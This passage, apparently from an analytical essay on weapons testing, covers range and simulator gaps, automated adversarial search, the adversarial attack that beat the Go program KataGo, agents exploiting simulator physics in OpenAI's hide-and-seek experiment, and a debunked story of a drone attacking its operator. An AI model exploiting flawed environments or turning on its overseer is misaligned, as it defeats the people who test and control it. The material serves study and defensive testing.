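Surrogates often differ from the threat in ways that matter to the weapon. DOT&E's *Test Limitations*, a model entry from the office's guidebook for test planners, uses the example of the Sea Shark, an invented missile that ships fire at incoming anti-ship cruise missiles. The target drones in the example differ from real cruise missiles in many ways, and the planners worry most about speed and altitude profile. The Sea Shark may perform better against these drones than it would in a war, and the entry concedes that this makes the relevance of the results questionable. The planners intend to buy a better target and to simulate the Sea Shark against all expected speeds and altitudes. They would check the simulation against live shots, but until the better target arrives, those shots will be at the same inadequate drones and cannot confirm the simulation's results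 for speeds and altitudes the drones don't reproduce.

The invented case is close to a real one. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources* for fiscal year 2024 notes that the Navy's supersonic target, the GQM-163, cannot fly the evasive maneuvers of supersonic anti-ship missiles or the steep dives of some others. For torpedo tests, the Navy uses American countermeasures, which work differently from foreign ones. Most radar emulators on ranges and in laboratories reproduce only the signal that an enemy radar transmits, without the processing that lets a real radar recognize jamming and protect itself. A crew that jams such an emulator therefore learns little about whether the jamming would have worked against a real radar.

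Test ranges also have too few emitters. A modern air defense uses many radars and jammers at once, and DOT&E says that no American range has the number or variety needed to reproduce their signals. The shortage affects every assessment of an electronic warfare system. Schmidt (2024), then the Pentagon's director of operational testing, told a House subcommittee that it had significantly limited what his office could assess about a new self-protection system for the F-15 fighter. The trade outlet FlightGlobal reports that DOT&E judged a new Navy jammer to be at least as good as its predecessor, but confined the judgment to "the threats tested on the open-air test ranges". Simulation reports likewise need to limit their conclusions to the threats that were simulated.

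Testers have access to some threats but aren't allowed to use them freely. A GPS jammer can disrupt civilian receivers well beyond the edge of a range, and DOT&E says that federal aviation rules at times prevent frequent, simultaneous jamming and spoofing (sending false signals) across several ranges. Jamming and spoofing are among the most likely wartime countermeasures against a drone that navigates by satellite, and among the hardest to test on a large scale. Safety rules also forbid flying targets directly at crewed warships, so the Navy tests close-in defenses on an old destroyer steered by remote control.

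Testers also have reasons to hold back. Foreign satellites, ships and listening posts can record what a range transmits, and the United States has as much reason as its enemies to keep its best wartime settings off the air. The Pentagon worries about published results too. In 2026 it said that it had removed 25 years of DOT&E's annual reports from public view. According to Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?*, it argued that adversaries could use AI to combine unclassified details into profiles of American vulnerabilities. (On August 17, POGO, a watchdog group, found the files still on the website, with only the links removed.)

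Simulation avoids most of these limits. Testers can simulate a jammer without permission from aviation regulators, and a simulation run in a closed building reveals less than a live test on an open range. For threats that analysts know about but testers cannot obtain or switch on, a simulator may well have the smaller u, if someone has modeled them.

### Gaps on both sides

In its fiscal 2024 report, DOT&E says that the Pentagon lacks both the simulated and the open-air infrastructure it needs to assess weapons in realistic combat. Its main example of simulated infrastructure is the Joint Simulation Environment (JSE), an air combat simulator that the Navy and Air Force now run together.

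| Threat | What ranges lack | What simulations lack |
|---|---|---|
| Dense air defenses | Enough emitters of enough kinds, and radars that react to jamming | Further aircraft, emitters and weapons in the JSE |
| Anti-ship missiles | Targets with realistic maneuvers and dives | Models of the foreign radars that help aim the missiles before launch |
| Hypersonic missiles | Targets that maneuver as the real ones do | A detailed simulation of the whole missile defense system |
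| Cyberattacks | More staff and expertise for attacking teams | Accredited ways to show what an attack does to a mission |

The report also found that the intelligence agencies had validated only two threat models for recent ship electronic warfare programs, a very small sample of the threats a fleet might face.

The gaps were much the same a year later. The fiscal 2025 edition of DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources*, part of an annual report dated March 2026, repeats the finding about the two models and the finding that rival powers develop weapons faster than American modelers produce validated, detailed models of them. There was some progress on live targets. A hypersonic target flew in a missile defense mission for the first time, and the Navy was working on better jamming equipment for its target drones. For unmanned systems, DOT&E wants surrogates that ranges keep permanently available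 and continuously update, and for autonomous systems it wants a credible simulated range. Programs that build autonomous weapons therefore cannot count on either kind of test to fill the other's gaps.

These findings support the claim that live tests are limited too, but they don't show that live tests and simulations miss the same threats. A range may lack a known jammer because of cost or safety, while a simulation may lack one because nobody has finished the model. Using both can therefore cover more known threats than either alone.

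### The F-35's simulator

The F-35 fighter has a pilot, so it isn't an autonomous weapon, but its initial operational test shows how far the Pentagon will accept simulation as test evidence when ranges fall short. The plan called for 64 mission trials in the JSE against modern threats fielded by near-peer adversaries "in realistic densities", in the words of an earlier DOT&E report. No open-air range could provide those threats at those densities. The JSE, first set up at Naval Air Station Patuxent River in Maryland, has cockpits and runs a software version of the aircraft, called F-35-in-a-box, in a simulated battlespace with models of enemy weapons.

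To validate the JSE, analysts compared its output with live test data. The Georgia Tech Research Institute (GTRI) developed methods for comparing the aircraft's component systems and its sensor fusion, the software that combines data from several sensors into one picture. In the open-air trials of attacks on air defenses, the F-35s had flown against radar signal emulators. Such flight data can show whether the simulated aircraft senses and reacts like the real one. But the simulator's main purpose was to supply threats that the ranges lacked. Testers had no range trials to compare those simulated threats with, so confidence in them had to rest on intelligence and engineering.

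The work ran more than three years late. On September 1, 2023, the program's executive committee accredited the JSE "with limitations", according to the fiscal 2023 edition of DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*. The simulator still had 65 deficiencies against its requirements, in the aircraft model, the battlespace, and the models of enemy and friendly systems. DOT&E assessed the workarounds, judged that the test would be adequate, and allowed it to proceed. The test team completed all 64 trials that month. Eleven were defensive missions against enemy aircraft, 22 were missions against cruise missiles, and each of the other 31 combined attacks on aircraft, ground targets and air defenses.

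The live part of the test consisted of 89 open-air mission trials and 75 weapon events, according to Schmidt. The simulator supplied the other 64 of the 153 mission trials, or 42 percent. US law does not count an assessment based exclusively on modeling and simulation as an operational test, but it allows a large simulated share. The fiscal 2024 edition of DOT&E's *Director's Introduction* says that the JSE "enabled adequate testing of the F-35" with dense threats that testers could not have assembled in the open air.

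That is a substantial endorsement, but "adequate" means only that the trials covered the missions and conditions in the approved plan. It doesn't mean that the aircraft did well, or that the plan included what an enemy will actually do. The results on combat effectiveness are classified, and the overall conclusions are blacked out in the copy of the test report described in POGO's *F-35 Testing Report Reveals Problems with Production Decisions*. The public therefore cannot tell whether pilots lost many more aircraft in the simulator than on the range, which would suggest that the ranges had been too easy or that the simulated threats were too strong.

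The endorsement also applied to only one configuration of the aircraft. The JSE was not accredited for later software, so testers did not use it for the next two versions they evaluated, according to an annex to the test report by DOT&E (2024). DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, which covers fiscal year 2025, puts the next accreditation in early fiscal 2027, about three years after the trials, and an enemy can change a good deal in that time. Ranges have this problem too, since DOT&E bought their radar signal emulators in 2014 and now wants them upgraded.

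### Missile defense

Missile defense depends even more on simulation, because each flight test requires a target missile, an interceptor and a large area of ocean. *Golden Opportunity* (Ryerson, Robinson and Kasubaski, 2025) describes simulation as a bridge from a limited number of physical tests to a much wider range of conditions. The Ground-based Midcourse Defense system, which is meant to protect the United States from long-range missiles, has attempted about 20 intercepts since 1999, and a little over half succeeded. If 11 of 20 independent attempts succeed, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 34 to 74 percent. The real uncertainty is larger, because the interceptor changed between tests. Simulation can reduce random scatter at low cost through repeated runs, which is not possible in a live program of this size.

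More live tests would not settle what decoys an enemy might use. In the early intercept tests, the mock warhead flew with balloons as decoys. Critics, including the physicist Theodore Postol and the Union of Concerned Scientists, objected that the balloons looked unlike the warhead and that the defenders knew in advance what to look for. An attacker could instead put the warhead inside one balloon and release it among empty ones, so the interceptor would have no distinctive object to find. Program officials replied that a new system has to begin with simple tests. In 2002 the Missile Defense Agency classified the details of its decoys, so it is hard for outsiders to judge whether later tests answered the criticism.

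The balloons were real objects in space, but according to the critics they were still a poor guide to an enemy's choices. This is a problem for anyone who prefers live tests because they are "real", but it doesn't make simulation a good substitute. According to DOT&E, safety and cost limits on flight tests make a detailed simulation of the whole missile defense system essential, yet the agency started work on one in 2018 and later ended the funding.

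### What real equipment adds

Defenders of live testing can reasonably answer that a range contains things its planners didn't put there, such as dust, glare, reflections from hillsides, worn parts and tired crews. According to DOT&E, operational test conditions "routinely reveal new vulnerabilities and failure modes". For example, in the F-35's live trials, every F-35A sortie flew with a stealth signature that failed to meet the standard, according to the test report quoted by POGO. The gun missed because of flaws in its design and installation, and maintenance problems made it hard to launch four aircraft together. A simulation would show these faults only if its modelers had included them.

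These surprises concern American equipment, though. Because live tests use real physics, they reveal what the builders got wrong about their own weapon and how it reacts to the threats on the range, but the range won't include an enemy jammer that the testers don't know about.

Live tests still have an indirect benefit. Suppose that sunlight on wet sheet metal confuses a drone's seeker during a live trial. An enemy could produce the same effect on purpose by laying out sheet metal. Fixing the seeker closes off that tactic before anyone has tried it, which may raise q. A simulation without glare would not have revealed the weakness. The benefit is greatest for sensors, radio links and other parts that respond to the physical world in ways that are hard to model. It is much smaller for an enemy's choices about where to hide, when to attack and what to sacrifice.

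### Free play and Millennium Challenge 2002

For those choices, testers need an opponent who is trying to win. The best-known American example is Millennium Challenge 2002, an exercise in which US Joint Forces Command combined live troops with computer simulation to try out new ways of fighting. It involved about 13,500 people and cost about $250 million. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded the opposing force, which represented a hostile state in the Persian Gulf.

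Van Riper sent orders by motorcycle courier and used lights to direct aircraft because the American side expected to intercept or destroy his electronic communications. When he received an ultimatum, he concluded that the Americans were about to attack and struck first. He launched a mass of cruise missiles at the fleet and sent in small boats, some on suicide missions. The combined attack overwhelmed the fleet's simulated defenses and sank, by the usual count, 16 warships, including an aircraft carrier. The controllers then restored the ships and continued the exercise.

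By Van Riper's account, they also told his side to switch on air defense radars where the Americans could destroy them, and forbade it to shoot at aircraft bringing in troops. He gave up command partway through and complained that the exercise had become a script for an American victory. Senior officers denied that anyone had rigged it. General Peter Pace, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that restoring the ships allowed nearly two more weeks of experiments with forces that would otherwise have sat idle. But Joint Forces Command acknowledged in its final report that controllers had eventually constrained the opposing force's free play until the outcome was scripted, which ensured an American victory.

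Pace had a point. The exercise had other things to investigate and the live troops were available only for a short time, so restoring the fleet was a reasonable way to continue. But a certification that dropped the first result and counted only the later ones would be indefensible, because an enemy would copy the first attack. Millennium Challenge tested operating concepts and did not certify a weapon, but a test agency with a delayed program and a fixed budget could face the same temptation.

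Van Riper sank the fleet in a simulation, although the episode is often told as an argument for realistic exercises over models. The surprise came from a person who was free to act, and the software calculated the consequences. Live free play also relies on calculation, since nobody fires real missiles at crewed aircraft in an exercise. On American ranges, Open-Air Battle Shaping combines the positions of real aircraft with modeled weapons, calculates which aircraft have been hit and removes them from the fight. If its missile model is wrong, a pilot in free play may learn to exploit that error rather than the opponent's weaknesses.

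Free play is therefore possible in simulation as well as in live tests. The JSE has "blue and red cockpits", as Schmidt told Congress, so people can fly for the enemy as well as for the American side. The cockpits don't guarantee free play, because a pilot can follow a script in a simulator as easily as in the air. Free play depends on whether the opposing players can choose their own tactics and have enough time to learn from defeats, and whether their victories stay in the record.

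Live opponents still have the advantage that they can use things nobody programmed. A commander in the field can put a messenger on a motorcycle, but in a simulator he needs a model of the messenger or an umpire willing to rule on what happens. Umpires can admit many improvised tactics, but they have to guess at the effects, and their guesses about how a seeker would respond to a strange object are unreliable. A simulator with human players can produce new combinations of modeled equipment, such as a mass attack by boats and missiles, and the weapon deserves some simulation credit if it survives them. New equipment, or a new physical effect, needs a live trial or at least a laboratory test with the real sensor.

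## The reply that automated opponents can find threats nobody scripted

People who play the enemy in a simulator can find attacks that no scenario writer planned, but they are slow and expensive, so a test program can afford only limited hours with them. Defenders of simulation can reply that software does the same job much faster. Testers let a search algorithm control the simulated enemy instead of replaying a list of threats. They reward it for defeating the weapon and run thousands of engagements overnight. The builders still supply the jammers, the terrain and the physics, but the algorithm searches for ways to use them and may find tactics that the builders never imagined.

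This answers part of the objection. Suppose the simulator contains a jammer, a hill and a decoy, but nobody has run a case in which the jammer switches on behind the hill ten seconds after the decoy appears. That tactic stays unmodeled until a search runs it. Searching such combinations can therefore lower u, the share of engagements in which the weapon meets an unmodeled threat. How much it lowers u depends on whether the enemy's surprises are mostly new uses of familiar equipment or new equipment. The missile crews who sent false launch signals to the Wild Weasels used radars they already had, so a search might have found that trick if the simulator had included how aircrews reacted to the signal.

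### How the searches work

The most direct method is search-based testing, which treats finding failures as an optimization problem. Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced a well-known version, adaptive stress testing, in 2015. They used it on ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The testers provide a simulator running the system, a definition of failure, and a list of disturbances the search may control, such as sensor noise and the other pilot's maneuvers, with a probability for each. The algorithm picks a sequence of disturbances, the simulator runs it, and the algorithm receives a score. It then keeps trying variations on the best-scoring sequences until the computing time runs out. The output is a set of failures that engineers can replay step by step.

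For a run with disturbances x₁ to x_T, the score has roughly this form:

score = log p(x₁) + … + log p(x_T) − penalty

Here p(x) is the probability of a disturbance. The penalty is zero if the system fails. Otherwise it is large and grows with the distance by which the system escaped failure, so a near miss scores higher than a wide one, which guides the search towards failure. The logarithm of a probability below 1 is negative, and less probable disturbances lower the score more, which steers the search towards the failures most likely to happen in service.

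An enemy's tactics don't have probabilities in this sense. If testers take the numbers from intelligence forecasts, the search will favor tactics that analysts already expect, when its purpose is to find the ones they don't. For a weapon, it seems better to replace the probabilities with costs or hard limits on, for example, the number of jammers, their power and the time a crew needs to set them up. That would keep the search within the 2023 directive's "realistic and practicable countermeasures" without anyone having to guess which ones the enemy will choose.

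Another method is to train an opponent against a fixed system. Adaptive stress testing usually produces particular sequences of events, whereas training produces a policy, a rule for choosing the next action in any situation, so the opponent can react to what the weapon does. Testers need a frozen copy of the weapon's software, a simulator, a list of actions open to the opponent, and a reward for beating the weapon. The opponent plays many engagements, and reinforcement learning makes the actions that led to wins more likely. This gives the testers an opponent specialized in beating this one system and a measure of how often it wins. Game theorists call the strongest possible policy against a fixed system a best response. Training only approximates it, so a better opponent may exist, and the weapon's success rate against the trained one is only an upper bound on its worst-case success rate.

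Engineers will want to fix whatever the opponent found, which leads to repeated best response. If they retrain the weapon only against the latest opponent, it may forget how to beat an earlier one, and the two sides can go round in circles as in rock-paper-scissors. Policy-space response oracles, which Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, avoid this by keeping the old strategies. The procedure starts with one or a few strategies for each side:

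1. Play every strategy of one side against every strategy of the other, and record the results in a table.
2. Calculate from the table how often each side should use each of its strategies to be hard to exploit.
3. Train a new best response for each side against the other side's mix.
4. Add the new strategies to the collection and start again, until new ones bring little improvement.

The output is a collection of strategies for both sides and a recommended mix of them.

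DeepMind used a related scheme for AlphaStar, its program for the video game StarCraft II, which in 2019 ranked above 99.8 percent of the players on the official ladder. Alongside the main agents, DeepMind trained exploiters to find weaknesses in the others. Some attacked only the current main agents, and others attacked the whole collection. An exploiter only had to find a strategy that worked, even if it played poorly in general, and the main agents then trained against it. For a weapon program, exploiters come closest to the kind of opponent that the reply depends on.

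### A drone and a jammer

An invented example shows how a search can find a failure that planners would miss. An autonomous drone flies for ten minutes to a target area. It navigates by satellite, compares its position with landmarks seen by a camera, and has an alarm for jamming. When the alarm goes off, the drone ignores the satellites and estimates its position from its own movements. The simulated enemy has one jammer and can use it for one minute. The search varies the minute (10 options), the place (20 options) and the power (5 options), which gives 1,000 cases. Each case is scored by how far the drone ends up from its target, and a distance over 200 meters counts as a failure.

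A planner who scripted three cases might put the jammer near the target at full power each time. The alarm goes off, and the drone switches to its backup and arrives within 10 meters of the right place.

The search starts with 30 random cases. Nearly all the errors are small, but in one case, with the jammer at low power in the sixth minute near a river, the drone misses by 45 meters. The search then varies that case. More power reduces the error to 8 meters, so the search goes back to low power. Starting a minute later raises the error to 120 meters, and moving the jammer along the bank raises it to 260. When the engineers replay the failure, they see that weak jamming shifted the drone's satellite-based position without setting off the alarm, and that over water the camera had no landmarks to reveal the error. The planner had assumed that stronger jamming was always worse.

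A computer could run all 1,000 cases. But two jammers give 499,500 pairs of different settings, and three give about 166 million combinations, so it soon becomes useful to have an algorithm that uses promising results to choose which cases to run next.

### What a search cannot reach

The search in the example can move the jammer, but it can't paint a false landmark on a roof or send false satellite signals unless someone thinks of adding those actions and modeling how the camera and receiver would respond. The same is true of physical effects such as glare. The search also can't find wartime reserve modes unless the modelers let it vary a radar's settings.

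A search can also exploit mistakes in the simulator. Suppose the simulator models the jammer's signal strength as proportional to the inverse square of distance, with no upper limit. When the drone flies very low directly over the jammer, the calculated signal becomes enormous, and the search may find a failure that no real jammer could cause.

OpenAI's 2019 hide-and-seek experiment is the best-known case of automated opponents finding tactics nobody scripted. Simulated hiders and seekers learned by playing hundreds of millions of rounds in a world of walls, ramps and movable boxes. The hiders built shelters, the seekers used ramps to climb over the walls, and the hiders learned to lock the ramps away. Then the seekers began climbing onto a box and riding it to the shelter. This worked because the simulator let players propel themselves even when they weren't on the ground, so a player standing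 on a box could move the box too. OpenAI's researchers had not planned for this "box surfing". In other runs, hiders pushed ramps out of the arena through the walls, and seekers used a ramp to launch themselves into the air. Players received the same reward for exploiting flaws in the software, such as by pushing ramps through walls, as for finding sound tactics such as building shelters.

An engineer can usually recognize a flying seeker as an error. A jammer model that is wrong by a factor of three is harder to spot, and an error in the weapon's favor is worse because it hides failures from the search. The sensible remedy is to repeat the important failures on real equipment. *MetAdv* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform for self-driving cars that links a simulator to physical vehicles, including five commercial models, so that testers can try simulated attacks on real cars.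 The short paper gives no failure rates. Hardware tests like these can expose false alarms, but testers won't repeat a case if the simulator wrongly showed that the weapon survived it.

A search that finds nothing is also hard to interpret. Suppose testers run 10,000 of the 499,500 two-jammer cases, about 2 percent, and the drone survives them all. If they had picked the cases at random, they could say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 of all the cases lead to failure. That still allows for about 150 failing cases, and an enemy needs only one that he can repeat. The calculation doesn't apply to a guided search, because it doesn't pick cases at random. When a good search finds nothing, that is still evidence, but its strength depends on how often the search finds flaws that exist.

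### The attack on KataGo

The board game Go offers a way to test whether automated opponents can find unscripted threats, because a computer can reproduce the game exactly. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture enemy stones by surrounding them. If a search for threats or a defense against them fails in Go, the cause can't be that the simulator left out a jammer or got the physics wrong.

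Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself, and training against an equally strong opponent might be expected to leave few simple weaknesses. It also searches ahead before each move, with an adjustable amount of search measured in "visits". With 4,096 visits, it is much stronger than the best human players.

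The researchers trained an opponent against a frozen copy of KataGo. It began with random play and faced old and weak versions first, then stronger ones as it started to win. It could run KataGo's neural network on any position and use the output to predict KataGo's reply, but it could not see the network's weights.

The first attacker was trained with 0.13 percent of the computing used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules in use. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and the attacker lost its next 1,000 games.

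They repeated the procedure against the repaired version and got a different kind of attack. The new attacker got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. It won all 1,048 games against the repaired KataGo without search and 95.7 percent of 1,052 games at 4,096 visits. It also won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits. Even at ten million visits, which can take more than an hour per move on good home hardware, it won 72 percent of 50 games. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent until shortly before the capture, often until one move before.

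The attacker was a poor Go player and lost to human amateurs. Training it took 2,223 GPU-days. Wang and colleagues estimated that this was 14 percent of the compute used to train KataGo. A later study put the figure at 10 percent because it used a higher estimate of KataGo's training compute.

This strongly supports the reply. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as the researchers knew, nobody had exploited either weakness. The researchers also tried several attacks written by hand, and none worked well against the repaired version. Testers who relied on scripts or on KataGo's record against strong opponents would have passed it.

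Self-play had not exposed the flaw because large rings of stones rarely form when two copies of KataGo play each other. According to *Go has been un-solved*, a discussion of the attack, they probably appeared in far fewer than one game in a thousand, too rarely for the network to learn a general way to judge them. A weapon that trains against copies of itself could develop a similar flaw.

The attacker had a frozen copy of its victim and could play as many games as it wanted. An enemy may lack those advantages when looking for an attack, but this one didn't need them once it had been found. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned it from game records and, without a computer's help, won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. Other people used it successfully against four other strong Go programs. An enemy who captures a few drones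 could study them at leisure and then teach his troops a trick that needs no computer. Testers always have a copy of their own weapon, so they ought to be able to search before the enemy does, though only for threats the simulator can represent.

### What became of the defenses

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 percent of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way, and the share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. The original attacker soon won almost no games. Wang and colleagues then trained it further against the improved KataGo, using about half as much computing as the first attack, and it won 47 percent of 400 games at 4,096 visits. The attack still relied on a ring of stones, in a slightly different form.

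Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defense after more training, along with two others. In one, they put KataGo through nine rounds of attack and repair, each time training KataGo to beat the latest attacker and then training the attacker to beat the repaired KataGo, much as a weapon program might do with repeated updates. In the other, they used a different kind of neural network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which evaluates the board by combining information from small neighboring patches, and KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might misjudge a ring too large to process locally. The researchers therefore trained a new program with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

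| Defended program | New attack | Attacker's wins | Attacker's computing, as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo of December 2023, trained on ring positions | "Gift" of two stones | 91% at 512 visits | 6% |
| The same | Ring | 65% at 4,096 visits, 27% at 65,536 | 13% |
| KataGo of May 2024, trained on more positions | Larger ring | 75% at 4,096 visits, 56% at 65,536 | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of repair | Ring, from the ninth attacker | 59% at 4,096 visits, 42% at 65,536 | 26% |
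| The same | Ring, from an attacker outside the nine rounds | 81% at 512 visits, 4% at 4,096 | 5% |
| Transformer program | Ring | 78% at 65,536 visits | 467% |

The last percentage looks odd because the transformer program had only a short training, while the attacker's total includes all the computing used for the original attack. Retraining the attacker took less computing than training the transformer program. With the search shown, all the programs in the table played at or above top human level.

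In the "gift" attack, the attacker sets up a position in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and a rule against repeating an earlier position then stops it from capturing a stone in return. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the study, KataGo's developer explains that this rule matters in fewer than 0.1 percent of positions, and that the network's predictions don't account for it in the positions the attack creates. More search usually reveals the blunder, so this flaw is easier to fix than the one involving rings.

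The defenses did make new attacks take more resources to develop, and KataGo lost less often when it had more time to search. After nine rounds of repair, it beat the attackers from every earlier round, most of them in more than 95 percent of games. But the repaired version was also weaker at ordinary Go, losing 66 percent of its games against the undefended KataGo. A weapon that engineers harden against each attack they find could likewise become less effective against threats it used to handle well.

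Most of the successful attacks were variations on one idea that a novice can learn to defend against in a few minutes. KataGo trained on many examples of it and still didn't learn the general principle. After engineers fix a weapon's response to a decoy, a test showing that it ignores that decoy is little evidence that it will ignore another, even one that looks nearly the same to a person.

KataGo's developer points out that there are a huge number of ways to arrange a fight around a ring. An attacker that finds one or two that work settles on them, because it can keep winning without finding the rest. The number of flaws a search reports can therefore depend more on when the search stopped than on how many exist. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as repairing them, so a program on a fixed budget will find it hard to run many more rounds.

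One remedy is a search that rewards variety. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that uses "quality-diversity" search to look for situations that expose a program's weaknesses. Such a search keeps the best example it has found of each of many kinds, instead of only the best one overall. It also needs no training, so it takes much less computation than the attack on KataGo. This should help with the problem the developer describes, although someone has to choose the features that distinguish one kind of situation from another.

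*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports a more encouraging result. Mixing convolutional and transformer layers reduced the measured success of the ring attack from 70 to 24 percent. But the test used 24 games, supplied by Wang and colleagues, that record an attack on KataGo, so it doesn't show what an attacker trained against the mixed network would find. Against the transformer program, the original attacker won only 2.5 percent of its games at 512 visits, but its retrained successor won 78 percent even when the program searched far more.

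The same thing has happened outside Go. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an automated attack on software that locates errors in quantum computers. Retraining the software cut the attack's success rate from 91 to 16 percent. A new attacker then found a different weak point, which accounted for most of its successes. *Position* (2025) describes the same cycle of attack, defense and new attack in image recognition research.

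KataGo's success against familiar opponents was almost no guide to q, the term in the earlier bound for its success against an unfamiliar one. Against the ring attack at 4,096 visits, q was about 3 percent, so even the pessimistic assumption that q is zero was nearly right. After the repairs of May 2024, KataGo won 44 percent of its games against the newest attack at 65,536 visits, which is a real improvement but still a poor result against an opponent that amateurs can beat.

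### From simulated to real air combat

The most famous military story about a simulated weapon inventing its own tactics is false. In June 2023 newspapers reported that a US Air Force drone had "killed" its operator in a simulation because the operator kept stopping it from attacking. Wood (2023) recounts in *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?* that the Air Force denied running any such simulation, and that the officer who told the story said he had been describing a thought experiment. Wood argues that one purpose of testing is to expose such behavior, and that testing is never complete because enemies will keep looking for ways to undermine a weapon.

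In August 2020, eight teams entered software pilots in the AlphaDogfight Trials, part of the Air Combat Evolution program at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). The software fought simulated close combat in F-16s armed only with guns. The winner, from the company Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five simulated fights. It often flew straight at its opponent and fired head-on, which safety rules forbid human pilots to practice. The software had therefore found an effective tactic that people had good reasons not to explore. But accurate head-on shooting depends heavily on knowing the other aircraft's exact position, which the simulator provided at every moment and no real sensor does.

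DARPA then moved to real flight. In December 2022 software pilots flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, with safety pilots on board. The program manager reported no major problems but some differences from the simulated results. By September 2023 the team had made 21 flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. That month the X-62A flew the first practice dogfights between a software pilot and a crewed F-16. DARPA has not published who won or how many of the software changes corrected errors inherited from the simulator.

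The DARPA program supports counting simulation results as evidence that software trained in a simulator can maneuver a real fighter at close quarters, though the software needed corrections that only real flights could have prompted. The opponent was an aircraft whose performance the Air Force knows as well as any in the world, so the flights tested how well the simulated physics matched real flight. DARPA's public accounts don't describe an opponent free to use jamming, decoys or other surprises, so the result is a poor guide to threats that the simulator lacked.

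*Software-Defined Defence*, a white paper from the German research institute fortiss (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026), proposes applying automated search to electronic warfare. It builds on OpenSBT, an open-source tool that searches for failures in automated driving. With the supplier DENSO, fortiss used the tool to test emergency braking, scoring each test case higher the closer the car came to a collision. The paper suggests using it on a drone's navigation or target-identification software, with jamming or spoofing as the goal of the search, which is close to the invented example of the drone at the river. It also describes comparing results from several simulators, which should help weed out failures caused by one simulator's mistakes.

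*AutonomyLens* (Agrawal, Garapati and Zhang, 2026) proposes a testing loop in which a language model reads the record of a failed simulated drone flight and writes harder versions of the scenario. In the paper's example, a search-and-rescue drone in a forested canyon loses the person it is tracking when gusts and poor satellite reception coincide, and the next scenarios have stronger gusts or an earlier loss of signal. The design is at an early stage, and the paper reports no test results. It identifies when to stop testing as an unsolved problem, because a loop that can always write another scenario does not show when there is enough evidence.

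Weapon programs could build such searches partly from TETRA's closed-loop threat models, because a search that tries tactics over a whole engagement needs a simulated threat that reacts to the weapon. But Sofia and colleagues have so far validated their method on faults and unusual conditions, and list jamming, spoofing and the denial of sensors as next steps. Under their timetable, researchers and industry would set up adversarial testing in 2026 and 2027, and an open benchmark for robustness between 2027 and 2029.

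## The reply that systems can be updated as the enemy adapts

KataGo's developer never found a lasting cure for the ring attack but could keep releasing repairs, and defenders of simulation can make a similar argument about weapons. They see a certificate as a temporary judgment about the weapon and the enemy as they were when testing ended. After that, success depends on how quickly the weapon's own side can observe a new threat, model it, find a counter, retest the weapon and send the fix to the field. The Australian Army Research Centre draws a similar lesson from the war in Ukraine and expects countries that adopt a faster innovation cycle to be best placed against near-peer adversaries.

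This view makes simulation more important, because even a single flight trial needs a range, a crew and suitable weather. If a fix has to go out within days, simulated results may be the only ones available. Proponents accept that unmodeled threats limit what a simulation can show on any given day, and propose to keep the share of engagements that involve such threats, u, small through constant updates. Whether that justifies more simulation credit depends on how long the whole update cycle takes and whether simulation is its fastest part.

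### The cycle in electronic warfare

The US Air Force has run a cycle like this since the Cold War. Its aircraft carry mission data files, which their receivers and jammers use to recognize and respond to each signal. When an enemy radar changes its signal, specialists can often rewrite the file without changing the hardware. The procedure is in the Department of the Air Force's *Electromagnetic Warfare Integrated Reprogramming* (2026), a 2021 manual with a March 2026 supplement from a fighter wing in South Korea.

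Intelligence agencies collect foreign signals, and a squadron in San Antonio flags those that have changed. Aircrews can also report after a mission that their equipment misread something. Intelligence analysts assess whether the change is real, but engineers can start work before that assessment is finished.

The engineers belong to reprogramming centers, such as the 53rd Electronic Warfare Group in Florida, which handles combat aircraft. They use analysis and laboratory tests to work out how the new signal affects each American system. They and the command responsible for the aircraft then decide whether to do nothing, change tactics, rewrite software, modify the hardware or buy new hardware.

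If they choose software, the center writes the change and tests it in a laboratory, using a computer simulation, engineering analysis, or real equipment fed with artificial signals. The manual calls for a flight test only "if required". The command then authorizes the new file, unit commanders decide whether to load it, and maintenance crews install it. In an emergency, new mission data goes out before anyone has checked that it works with the equipment that loads it onto the aircraft. The Air Force therefore already relies on simulation alone for some updates, though these are changes to systems that have flown before.

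In September 2023 Colonel Joshua Koslov, then commander of the 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing, set what he called a "moonshot" goal of completing the cycle in three hours (C4ISRNET, *Spectrum Warfare Wing's Koslov eyes fast retooling for 'wicked' threats*, 2023). During the Cold War the cycle could take weeks or months, because the signal had to go back to a laboratory and the fix had to return to the field (DefenseScoop, 2024). Koslov reported the wing's progress in June 2024, after its first internal exercise (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *How the Air Force Slashed EW Update Time From Weeks to Hours*). His successor, Colonel Larry Fenner, said in September 2025 that the wing had halved the time needed to reprogram waveforms in some cases (Breaking Defense, 2025).

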